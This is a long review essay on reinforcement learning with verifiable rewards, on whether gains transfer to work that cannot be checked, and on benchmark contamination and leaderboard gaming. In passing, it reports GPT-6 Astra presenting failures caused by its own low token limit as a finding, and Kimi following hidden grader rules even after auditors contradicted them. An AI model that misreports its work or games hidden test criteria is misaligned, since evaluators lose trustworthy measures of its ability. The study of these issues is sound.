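Another 2025 paper, *ProRL* by Liu and colleagues, suggests that earlier training runs were too short and too narrow, since most stayed within one subject and stopped before the model had explored much. ProRL uses more steps and a broad mix of tasks. A penalty discourages the model from drifting away from a reference copy, and ProRL regularly updates that copy so that the model can move further from where it began. Liu and colleagues reported that the trained model could solve some problems that the base model could not, even with extensive sampling. According to Wen and colleagues, Liu's team also acknowledged some loss at large *k*.

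Few groups have tested the recipe, partly because the short runs look discouraging. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, describes a comparison on 30 problems with 64 tries each. The base model solved 20 problems and the trained model solved 19, including none of the ten that the base model had failed. The team then canceled a planned longer run. That may have been a sensible way to save money, but it leaves the claim about longer training untested.

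*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) offers some evidence for each side. It examines 29 school mathematics problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before training and right afterward. The untrained model solved all 29 within 64 tries. But in another experiment, 2,000 more training steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% after a run seemed to have leveled off. Those figures measure accuracy on a single try, so the model may have learned to solve new problems or may have become more reliable on problems it could already solve.

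*AuXSpec* (2026) provides a stronger case for new ability. In it, a model with 27 billion weights learned to write formal specifications, which state precisely what a program must do. With 256 tries, the model solved 96.3% of about 300 problems after reinforcement learning, up from 85.7% before. It solved 33 problems that the earlier version never did, and failed only one that the earlier version had solved. But the gap between the two versions had narrowed from 13.0 points at 128 tries to 10.6 at 256, so the earlier version could probably have solved some of the 33 with more tries.

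### Rewards that carry no information

Some evidence for elicitation comes from training with rewards that don't favor correct answers. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of contest problems, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded. Rewarding wrong answers raised it by 24.1 points. Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so the training must have brought out something that was already in the model.

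Shao and colleagues think the training strengthened a habit of writing out computer code while reasoning, without running it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65% of its answers before the training and in more than 90% afterward. The same rewards often didn't improve Llama and OLMo models, which may not have had a useful habit to strengthen.

Random rewards can strengthen a model's habit because GRPO limits how far one update can change a probability. Suppose the limit is 20% and the model gives a certain word a probability of 0.5. With random rewards, the algorithm tends to push the probability back down if it rises above 0.6 and back up if it falls below 0.4, so the probability changes little. A word with a probability of 0.85 would have to exceed 1.02 to trigger the downward push, which is impossible. Only the upward push remains, so words that were already likely become more likely.

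Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that Qwen had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a benchmark newer than both models, neither completed any problem word for word. Random rewards might therefore have helped Qwen recall answers it had memorized.

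To test this, Wu and colleagues generated long arithmetic problems that could not have been in any training data. Rewarding correct answers steadily improved Qwen on these problems until it did better than the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined its performance.

These experiments suggest that contamination likely caused much of the gain, but they don't rule out other explanations. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, still lists three competing explanations: the bias toward likely words, contamination, and the strength of the model before training. It also reports that the gains largely vanished on the 2025 AIME.

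Contamination also complicates the results of Yue and colleagues, who relied mainly on Qwen2.5 models. If a base model has memorized a solution, it will eventually produce that solution given enough tries, and pass@k will count this as reasoning ability. The concern is serious for MATH-500 but not for Minerva, where the Qwen model could complete fewer than 1% of the problems. The 9-point lead there needs another explanation. Training on ordinary mathematics problems may, for example, have made the model worse at Minerva's physics.

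### Experiments that control pretraining

Experiments on larger models have not settled the dispute. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied RLVR to a base model with a trillion weights, which learned faster and reached a higher level than one with 104 billion. They describe an early "discovery" phase that expands what the model can solve, followed by a long "sharpening" phase that makes it reliable. But they also say discovery unlocks "dormant pathways", which sounds more like elicitation. It is very hard to establish whether an ability was dormant or absent in a base model trained on an enormous quantity of text.

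Some researchers have therefore built small models whose entire pretraining they control. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, 2025) trained models with 100 million weights on artificial word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. (Xiang Yue is not the Yang Yue who led the study of base models.) They then trained the models further with reinforcement learning on problems of various lengths and measured pass@128.

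On problems of 2 to 10 operations, training raised pass@1 but never pass@128. On longer problems, it raised pass@128 by up to 42 points when the training problems took 11 to 14 operations. The base model could occasionally solve problems of that length. Training on much easier or much harder problems worked less well. Zhang and colleagues think this explains why earlier studies disagreed. Yue and colleagues tested mathematics and programming, which pretraining covers heavily, whereas studies that found new ability often used unfamiliar artificial tasks.

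Another experiment varied how often the pretraining text included a particular kind of story, which appeared only in problems with two operations. When these stories made up 0.1% of the text or less, reinforcement learning could not teach the model to solve longer problems set in them. When they made up 1%, it could teach the model to solve even problems with 20 operations.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, went further and checked every step their model took. They invented a language with 20 symbols and rules for replacing short strings with single symbols. In pretraining, the model saw only one rule applied at a time. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for reducing a long string to a target symbol within 256 tokens. On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time took more than 256 tokens.

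At the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of 32 problems, even with 1,024 tries at each. After training, it could solve problems at these levels within 16 tries. It had learned to combine rules into single steps. For example, if *ae* becomes *c* and *bc* becomes *a*, it could turn *bae* directly into *a*. These combined steps became more common than single rules only after about 12,500 rounds of training, so a shorter study would have missed them.

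Abdulsalam and colleagues also trained a model to imitate only its own successful attempts, and the result shows why failures are useful. The model improved faster at first but then leveled off, because it copied everything in the successful attempts, including invalid steps that happened to do no harm. GRPO instead discourages steps that are more common in failures.

The main result also held for Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, on simplifying logic circuits. At four levels of difficulty with 40 problems each, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 within 16 tries. Before this training, the model rarely solved any, even with 1,024 tries. On 7 of 9 circuits, the trained model also correctly applied a shortcut that its training had never required.

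The token limit somewhat exaggerates these results. With a longer limit, the base model might well have solved many of the same problems by the slower method. Training gave the model a shorter way to do something it could already do. In practice that is still a new ability, because every real model has a limit on how much it can write.

A model can sometimes learn a task that it initially never solves. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a small Qwen model failed every attempt at a family of artificial tasks, and training it with a reward for complete success taught it nothing. The researchers then gave it partial credit for each test it passed, until it occasionally passed them all. When they switched back to rewarding only complete success, its score rose by nearly 100 points. The model's apparent limit depended on how the verifier awarded credit, which a developer can change. This supports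 Jason Wei's view that a graded score makes it easier to train a model on a task.

### What solved open problems imply

The AI proofs of 2026 don't settle whether training only brings out what was there. No model could have memorized a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody had proved it before Levent Alpöge and Claude did in November 2026. But Yue and colleagues claim that the base model could have produced the trained model's solutions in a feasible number of tries, not that every solution is in the pretraining text. Testing that claim on the open problems would mean giving them to the base models behind these systems, which the labs keep private. The labs also use more than RLVR to train their models, so the proofs can't show how much RLVR contributed.

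The elicitation account in this strict form is probably wrong for long proofs, as a simple calculation suggests. Suppose a proof takes 40 steps, and a base model gets each one right half the time. It will produce the whole proof about once in a trillion tries. If training raises the success rate for each step to 95%, the model will produce the proof about once in eight tries. The base model could already take every step, but in practice it would not have completed the proof.

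A solution can therefore consist entirely of steps the base model knew, even if the base model would practically never have produced it. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR generally works this way, improving a model at simpler tasks so that it can solve the complex problems that contain them. Abdulsalam and colleagues compare their model's shortcuts to lemmas, the intermediate results that mathematicians prove once and then reuse. Much human mathematics also combines known techniques in new ways, so this kind of novelty isn't trivial. But the solved problems don't establish that training can supply a basic step that the base model lacks altogether.

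Practice on related skills can help too. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 36 billion weights to write programs for contest problems, and its accuracy leveled off at about 33%. When they first trained it to judge whether other programs were correct, its accuracy on contest problems reached about 38% with a similar amount of reasoning.

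In the 40-step example, a developer couldn't train the model on the full proof because the model would never complete it correctly. But the model would solve a problem of five such steps about 3% of the time, which is roughly the minimum success rate that labs look for. Training on those problems would make each step more reliable, bringing ten-step problems within reach, and then longer ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes training in stages for much the same reason. How far a developer can improve a skill this way depends on whether there are checkable problems at each level of difficulty, and on whether the model learned the basic steps from its pretraining text, which the developer also chose.

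## Do gains in mathematics and code carry over to work that cannot be checked?

A lab can have a model attempt contest problems millions of times, but it can't have the model practice choosing research projects that often, because it may take months to find out whether a choice was good. Models may still get better at such choices through *transfer*, in which training on some tasks improves a model's performance on others it didn't train on.

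The rival views imply different amounts of transfer. If developers' choice of targets decides where models excel, training on mathematics should make a model better at mathematics and not much else. If most skills depend on one general ability, the same training should help almost everywhere. People who emphasize verifiers have to assume that transfer is fairly weak, because otherwise they can't explain why models lag on work that no program can score.

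Hardly anyone disputes that closely related skills improve together. For example, Kimi K3.1 Pro's skill at programming is probably why it stayed good at hacking after Moonshot removed the material on cyberattacks. But people disagree about how far gains spread.

### Training on mathematics alone

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 openly available reasoning models on mathematics, on other reasoning tasks (such as coding, science questions and planning) and on tasks that need little reasoning (such as following instructions). For most of the models that did well at mathematics, the gains did not carry over to other areas.

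To compare models, Huan and colleagues used a transferability index, which is roughly

100 × (average relative gain on the other benchmarks) / (average relative gain on mathematics benchmarks).

Suppose training raises a model's mathematics score from 40% to 60%, a relative gain of 50%, and its score on other tests from 50% to 55%, a relative gain of 10%. The index is 20, because the second gain is 20% of the first. If the model gets better at mathematics and worse on the other tests, the index is negative. The index is unreliable for a model that barely improved at mathematics, because dividing by a tiny gain can make any change on the other tests look huge.

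The models in this survey differed in size, data and training method, so Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment in which they trained versions of one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone. They trained one version by reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers, and others to imitate worked solutions. The reinforcement learning version also improved in other areas, but the versions trained by imitation often lost general abilities.

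The likely reason is that imitation trains a model to reproduce someone else's text word by word, including habits unrelated to getting the answer right. Reinforcement learning strengthens some of what the model already writes, so it should disturb the rest less. Huan and colleagues found that imitation changed both the model's internal activity and its choice of words much more than reinforcement learning did.

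The amount of transfer therefore depends on how developers train a model as well as what they train it to do. This supports the general-ability view, because labs now rely heavily on reinforcement learning. It also weakens the survey's discouraging result, since many openly available reasoning models learned by imitating stronger ones.

But reinforcement learning doesn't always preserve other skills. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning made its base model worse at following exact instructions, although that run was very long and started from a model with no conversational training. Imitation can also work well when the examples cover the skill, as when DeepSeek used it to make the same model better at following exact instructions.

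The larger problem is that a program can score nearly everything Huan and colleagues tested, including whether a model follows instructions. Their experiment shows that gains can spread between checkable tasks, but it provides little evidence about whether they carry over to work that has no reliable automatic score.

### Training in six domains

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at which tasks benefit. They collected about 92,000 automatically checkable problems in six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, simulation (such as predicting a program's output) and questions about tables. They then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 models on single domains and on mixtures of them.

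The model improved easily at mathematics, code and science, even when the training problems came from another domain. It improved substantially at logic, simulation and table problems only when it trained on those domains directly. Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to pretraining, which includes much more mathematics, code and science. If they are right, training in one subject can bring out skills the model already has in another, but it can't make up for too little pretraining in that subject.

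This partly supports both views. Gains do spread, as the general-ability view predicts, but mostly to subjects common in the text developers chose for pretraining. Although a program could mark all six kinds of problem, some still needed training of their own.

Cheng and colleagues didn't test work that cannot be checked, but if the pattern extends to it, transfer should be strongest in the domains that pretraining text covers best. Essays and business letters are plentiful online, but examples of good research judgment are harder to find because papers describe the projects that worked and rarely mention the ones a sensible researcher decided not to start.

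Experiments from 2026 show that transfer can be irregular even between closely related tasks. Zhang, Guo and colleagues found that training a model to judge programs also made it better at writing them, but the mathematics training that Wen and colleagues studied did not improve scores on the physics-heavy Minerva benchmark.

The history of benchmark scores shows a similar limit. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits trend lines to four measures of progress. Progress sped up on three of them when reasoning models arrived, namely the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests. After a one-off jump, reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models on these measures. All three lean heavily on mathematics and programming, and Epoch AI warns that progress on harder-to-check work may not have sped up in the same way.

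The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML benchmark, followed a single straight line. WeirdML is also a coding test scored by a program, but it allows only five submissions and no outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. If the faster progress came from a general ability, it should have appeared here too. But the evidence is thin because the data include only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

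Even mathematics and software engineering, the two most heavily trained subjects, don't improve at the same rate. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down Epoch AI's index by subject. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads overall, with 166 points to 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and it set a record of 170 in mathematics. In software engineering it trails Fable by 164 to 167. That gap is small. The index rose 20 points in the roughly 14 months between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, and at that pace a three-point gain takes about two months.

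### Judgment without quick feedback

In November 2026, METR tried to measure some of the work that these studies leave out. Its update included tasks that were much longer, and more open-ended, than those in its original set. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, but that models still trailed experts on tasks that require judgment and give no fast feedback.

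In one task, a model designs a new evaluation of AI systems, and METR's researchers score the design. The scoring is difficult to automate because an evaluation can run perfectly and still be worthless, for example if it measures something already known or if a model can pass it by a shortcut. METR describes the designs produced by newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

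Press accounts of the result are more negative. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The two descriptions may be compatible, since a design can meet a minimum standard without being one a busy researcher would want to use. METR's description is more useful for judging progress because it compares newer models with older ones.

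In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Philosophy has no answer key, so measured accuracy depends on whose judgments count as correct. A model could do badly because it reasons poorly or because its standards differ from those of the people it is compared with.

It's hard to say which view these results favor. Labs have an interest in automating AI research, including the design of evaluations, but probably little interest in scoring philosophy. If they have trained models heavily on evaluation design and the models are still only borderline at it, then a lab's interest in an ability is not enough to produce it. If they haven't, because they had no way to score the attempts, the result fits the verifier view and the target-selection view equally well. The improvement over the year could come from general progress or from training on similar work.

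### OpenAI's own research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents succeed without help on work its researchers gave them. The estimate is 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model to produce answers. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes these inference tasks as complex. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, OpenAI's estimate is 46%, up from 23% in March.

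A simple version of the verifier view would predict the opposite order for the first two. A program can check inference code by timing it and comparing its output with that of a slower version known to be correct. Deciding whether an unusual fluctuation in a training run needs attention takes more judgment, and the answer may not be clear until much later.

Some of the difference could still come from how easy the work is to check. Testing inference code properly may tie up expensive hardware for a long time, and slow tests kept DeepSeek from doing much reinforcement learning on software. Tests also don't show whether other engineers will be able to maintain the code. The 79% may overstate the agents' ability. If most training runs are healthy most of the time, an agent that always reported no problems would often be right, so the figure's meaning depends on how OpenAI counted success.

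Task length could explain the whole gap between monitoring and inference tasks. A 79% success rate means odds of about 3.8 to 1 and a 25% rate means odds of 1 to 3, which differ by a factor of about 11. At the rate METR found on its original tasks, four doublings in length would cut the odds by the same factor. Lengths would differ by that much if a typical monitoring task took a person half an hour and a typical inference task took eight hours. Comparing monitoring and inference tasks of the same length would show how much of the gap has other causes.

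Context probably matters as well. An engineer who works on inference knows the company's hardware, its existing code and what colleagues have already tried. Some of that knowledge is likely not written down, so an agent can't read it. Benchmark tasks usually come with everything needed to solve them, so a model can program very well on a benchmark and much worse inside a particular company.

Length and context therefore seem more likely than checkability to be the main causes of the low inference score. If so, the score is weak evidence about whether skills transfer to unchecked work, because the agents may be failing at a subject they have trained on heavily.

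### Epoch AI's own work

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested whether six leading models could do five categories of work that Epoch AI does regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. Models had to find relevant context and use tools, as an employee would. Epoch AI graded the results against the criteria it would apply to an employee's work, and a model's score is the share of criteria it met. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely automate the task.

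Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, averaging 65%. Hong and colleagues treat this as a failure because a manager would have rejected or revised every output. Partial credit makes the models look closer to replacing an employee than they are. If a task had ten criteria and a model met each one 65% of the time, independently of the others, it would meet all ten about 1.3% of the time. Real mistakes tend to cluster, so the true figure could be considerably higher.

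The models did better at well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, and worse when they had to use judgment or pick up a pattern from examples. Fable designed a crowded, hard-to-understand graphic despite being given many examples of Epoch AI's style, while the organization's designer produced a simple chart.

In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low for the models it was studying, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A program could easily have counted the empty answers. Astra had the evidence it needed but didn't identify its own setup as a possible cause. Many people would consider questioning one's own setup a basic part of research judgment.

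The results also give the general-ability view some support. The two models that scored highest on this office work also ranked first and second on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which consists largely of automatically scored tests. Doing better on benchmarks seems to go with doing better at office work, although six models are too few to say how closely.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with six newer models. None produced work that met the standard for employees, including the two that then led the index.

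### A lower level or a slower rate

Models can be worse at work that cannot be checked than at work that can, yet improve just as quickly at both. In that case, gains are carrying over, but with a delay. If models improve more slowly at work that cannot be checked, the gap will widen.

With time horizons, the two cases look different. Suppose a model's horizon on benchmarks is 32 times its horizon on real work. That is five doublings, so if both horizons double every 3.6 months, the horizon on real work will stay 18 months behind. If instead the horizon on real work doubles only every 7.2 months, while the benchmark horizon still doubles every 3.6 months, the ratio will double every 7.2 months, reaching 64 and then 128.

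The writer Ramez Naam thinks the gap is widening. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compares horizons estimated from benchmark scores with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, instead of the usual 50%, the estimates for the same models are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark extrapolations predict.

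Naam estimates from benchmarks that the best models of September 1 could do 26.7 hours of work. That is 133 times OpenAI's central internal estimate, so OpenAI's figure for the work they can do reliably must be about 12 minutes.

Part of this gap may come from whose time researchers measure. METR's baselines come mostly from people who are new to the task. Its original 2025 study found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's software as its regular maintainers did. If OpenAI's times are those of its own experienced staff, a task that takes them 12 minutes might take a newcomer one to four hours. That would explain much of the gap without any failure of transfer.

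The lengths of METR's time horizons are uncertain even within its own data. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons while allowing for errors in the human times. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. ErnestScribbler notes that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which could still distort the doubling time and can't be tested with the available data.

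Rates of improvement are therefore a better basis for comparison than levels, so Naam's claim about slower growth matters more than the 12-minute figure. There are two reasons to doubt that claim. The benchmark side of the comparison is an extrapolation, because METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours. Measurements at the 80% threshold are also very sensitive to tasks that nobody could complete as described, an objection Naam also discusses.

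If 15% of the tasks employees assign are impossible, an agent must succeed on 94% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% overall. If success falls with task length as it does on METR's tasks, the 80% horizon shrinks to about a fifth of what it would otherwise be, while the 50% horizon shrinks only to about two-thirds. If 20% or more of the tasks are impossible, an agent can never reach 80% overall.

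OpenAI's results for longer tasks look quite different. Success on two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23% to 46%, which nearly triples the odds. By METR's conversion between odds and task length, that equals about 1.75 doublings of the time horizon. If the later figure is from October, the horizon doubled about every four months, close to METR's 3.6 months. The conversion is rough because OpenAI's tasks may not get harder with length at the same rate as METR's. Researchers may also have learned to give agents more suitable work.

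Both trends could be real. Agents may have become much better at long tasks while still failing a persistent share of short ones, because the short ones were badly specified or depended on information the agent couldn't get. In that case, the 80% horizon would hardly move even though agents were improving quickly. There is little sign of slower improvement on OpenAI's longer tasks, but these are mostly research and engineering, so they can't show whether judgment is improving as fast.

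Epoch AI's scores could understate improvement for another reason. Hong and colleagues removed a basic charting task from their test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If a model scored 100% on one of six equally weighted tasks and 65% on each of the others, its average would be about 71%. Dropping the first task would lower the average to 65%, although the model hadn't changed. If a test keeps only unsolved tasks, the gap it measures can stay the same even as models become able to do more work.

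There isn't yet a rate of improvement to compare for judgment itself. In METR's evaluation-design ratings, models were clearly below the bar one year and borderline above it the next. That is too little data to tell whether progress is steady or approaching the lower plateau that Toby Ord expects for skills without an automatic check. According to Newsroom America, METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

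## How much of a rising benchmark score comes from aiming at the benchmark?

Most of the evidence about where models excel consists of benchmark scores, and developers know which benchmarks customers and rivals will look at. A model's score can rise for four reasons:

- The training data contained the test's own questions or answers.
- The model practiced on tasks that resemble the test.
- The developer tried several versions of the model, or several ways of running it, and reported the best result.
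- The model got better at the skill that the test's designers wanted to measure.

Gains from practice on tasks similar to a benchmark's are real improvement to the extent that they carry over to other tasks. A model that works through thousands of invented contest problems may become better at mathematics in general, but if it mainly learns what the contest's answers tend to look like, it will be better only at the contest.

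Karpathy (2025), in *2025 LLM Year in Review*, argued that benchmarks invite this kind of practice because they need an objective way to score answers, and anything with an objective score can serve as an environment for reinforcement learning. Developers can train on synthetic tasks close to the test questions without using the questions themselves. Karpathy thought that teams in the labs "inevitably" do this, and that a model might therefore beat every benchmark and still fall short of general intelligence.

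Developers can also overfit to a benchmark without intending to. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) points out that when many teams try to raise the same popular score, they keep the techniques that suit that test. Neither argument includes an estimate of how many points targeting adds, so researchers have had to measure it.

### Test questions in the training data

The simplest experiment is to train a model on the test on purpose. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers trained a small Qwen model on about 10,000 ordinary examples plus three copies of six entire benchmarks, including the answers. It averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, versus 42.5% for a version trained on 15,000 ordinary examples. But a version trained on 1.2 million ordinary examples averaged 61.2%, so a large amount of ordinary data helped more than three copies of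 the answers.

For models already on the market, researchers have to infer what was in the training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four openly available base models by giving each a few solved examples and a benchmark question, then letting it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base often went on to write other questions from the same benchmark, with their answers. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, including a typo in one of the official solutions.

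The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, counting every reproduced question as wrong. ERNIE fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, and from first place among the four models to last. The others lost between 1.3 and 5.0 points.

This adjustment probably overstates how much the leaked questions raised ERNIE's scores, because ERNIE might have solved many of them anyway. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it reproduced 80.1% of the questions. Judging by the published scores, it answered about 92% of those correctly, and about 86% of the rest. On OpenBookQA, a science quiz, the figures are about 99% and 97%. ERNIE may also have seen the questions it didn't reproduce, so these small gaps don't prove that the leak had little effect.

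Leaked test questions matter less for comparing models if all the models benefit equally. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared models' accuracy on original questions with their accuracy on paraphrases. Small models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions scored about 19 points higher on the originals, after a correction for differences in difficulty. But switching to paraphrases hardly changed the ranking of 47 public models. The rank correlation was 0.997, and no model moved more than three places.

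Those public models came from families such as Llama 2 and Qwen1.5, which predate the large reinforcement learning runs of 2025. Paraphrases also can't detect every kind of targeting. Xiao and Cheng detected models trained on the paraphrases themselves only by comparing the paraphrases with newly written questions.

### Why OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software repairs on which DeepSeek's R1-Zero barely improved, had both leaked answers and faulty scoring. For each problem, the model receives a bug report from one of 12 public Python projects and the code as it was before the repair. Hidden unit tests then check the model's changes. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, after engineers had removed faulty problems from an older version, and developers came to report scores on it routinely.

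In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. Engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a detail missing from the bug report, such as a particular function name, and others checked for features nobody had requested.

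That is 82 flawed problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If a model can't pass those without inside knowledge, the highest score it can fairly earn is about 83.6%. The best models had reached 80.9%, up only six points in six months. The slowdown may therefore have come more from faults in the test than from limits on the models.

OpenAI's other reason was contamination. OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over as many as 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, the hidden tests required a parameter that the bug report didn't mention, and GPT-5.2's reasoning shows that it got the parameter from training data about a later release of the software.

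Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, but memorization of the benchmark may not explain all of them, because the software's release notes are public and an experienced programmer might remember them too. OpenAI did not estimate how much contamination had raised scores overall. The two faults also interact, because flawed tests lower the score of a model that relies on the bug report and help one that has memorized the fix.

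### Rewriting a test

Researchers can check for overfitting by writing a new test as similar as possible to the old one. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) did this for GSM8K, where the best models had scored above 95%. The method came from a 2019 study that rebuilt ImageNet, a standard image recognition test. Accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new test, GSM1k, according to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research.

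Programming tests now become outdated quickly. In May 2026, VentureBeat reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 scored zero on DeepSWE, a new set of coding tasks, compared with 39% on the older SWE-bench Pro. DeepSWE was also harder, so leaked SWE-bench Pro questions may not explain the whole drop. By November, DeepSWE was familiar enough that other researchers had built MaxxBench, which makes small changes to 89 DeepSWE tasks, such as requiring lowercase file names.

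*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that scores fell between the two versions, from 75.8% to 62.5% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and from 83.8% to 68.0% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose failure rate almost doubled. This looks like overfitting, but the changes may also have made the tasks harder for any model. A fair control would be a model of similar skill that had never trained on anything like DeepSWE, which would be hard to find.

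Kimi also seems to have learned some rules that appear only in a test's hidden grader. One task in Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, asks for a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. When asked to list its instructions, Kimi gave all four vocal ranges that the grader checks, although the task doesn't mention them. Kimi might have guessed the ranges from its knowledge of music, but guessing is a harder way to explain an earlier audit, in which Kimi kept following a hidden rule even after the auditors had edited the task to contradict it. While solving 63 tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated apparent hidden rules on nine, compared with one for its predecessor.

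OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's launch announcement, reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. On a fresh version that OpenAI built for internal use, with flaws from the previous three months, Astra scored 39.0%. The older GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. The newer flaws may well be harder to exploit, so targeting may not explain the whole drop. Astra led Sol by 33.5 points on the new flaws and 21.5 on the old ones, which suggests that Astra was better at this work, even if the 100% overstated its ability.

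### The best of many versions

Chatbot Arena, now run by LMArena, was probably the best-known ranking of chatbots in 2025. Visitors type whatever they like, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into ratings much like those in chess. Because visitors write the questions, there is no fixed list to leak.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that companies could still influence their ratings. Before releasing Llama 4, Meta tested 27 private versions of its models on the site. A company could keep the version that did best and never reveal how the others had scored. (Several members of Singh's team work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.)

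Choosing the best result raises the reported score even if all versions are equally good. Suppose every version deserves a rating of 1200, and luck in the voting typically moves a measured rating up or down by 10 points. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the best of several versions will score, on average, as follows.

| Versions tested | Average rating of the best one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1200 |
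| 2 | 1206 |
| 10 | 1215 |
| 27 | 1220 |
| 50 | 1222 |

A 20-point advantage is small, meaning a model wins about 53% of votes, but it can move the model up several places in a crowded ranking. When Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, the copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly points out that those two ratings are within the margin of error, but a company that can choose between them can publish whichever came out higher by chance. LMArena also estimated that 50 private tests give an advantage of only about 11 points, assuming 3,000 votes per model, and noted that the advantage shrinks as new votes arrive. If a released model collects as many votes as it had in testing, the boost from chance falls by about half.

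Singh and colleagues' simulations had suggested much larger gains. One passage of their paper gives about 100 points from testing 10 versions, and another gives about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena replied that these gains depend on how much the simulated versions vary, which Singh's team had chosen arbitrarily. LMArena's estimate is more convincing for equally good versions, but real versions differ, and a company that tests 27 can pick the one whose style voters like best. LMArena considers this a benefit of testing. Willison thought it encouraged companies to game the ranking, and complained that LMArena had ignored this point in its first replies.

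Frequent testing also gives a company more of the site's data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of it, while 83 models with openly available weights had together received less than a third. To measure how much the data helped, they trained three versions of a small Cohere model, with 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples coming from the site. On 500 questions from Chatbot Arena, with a language model as the judge, the versions beat or matched a Llama model 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time, respectively. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the version with the most Arena data did slightly worse than the one with none.

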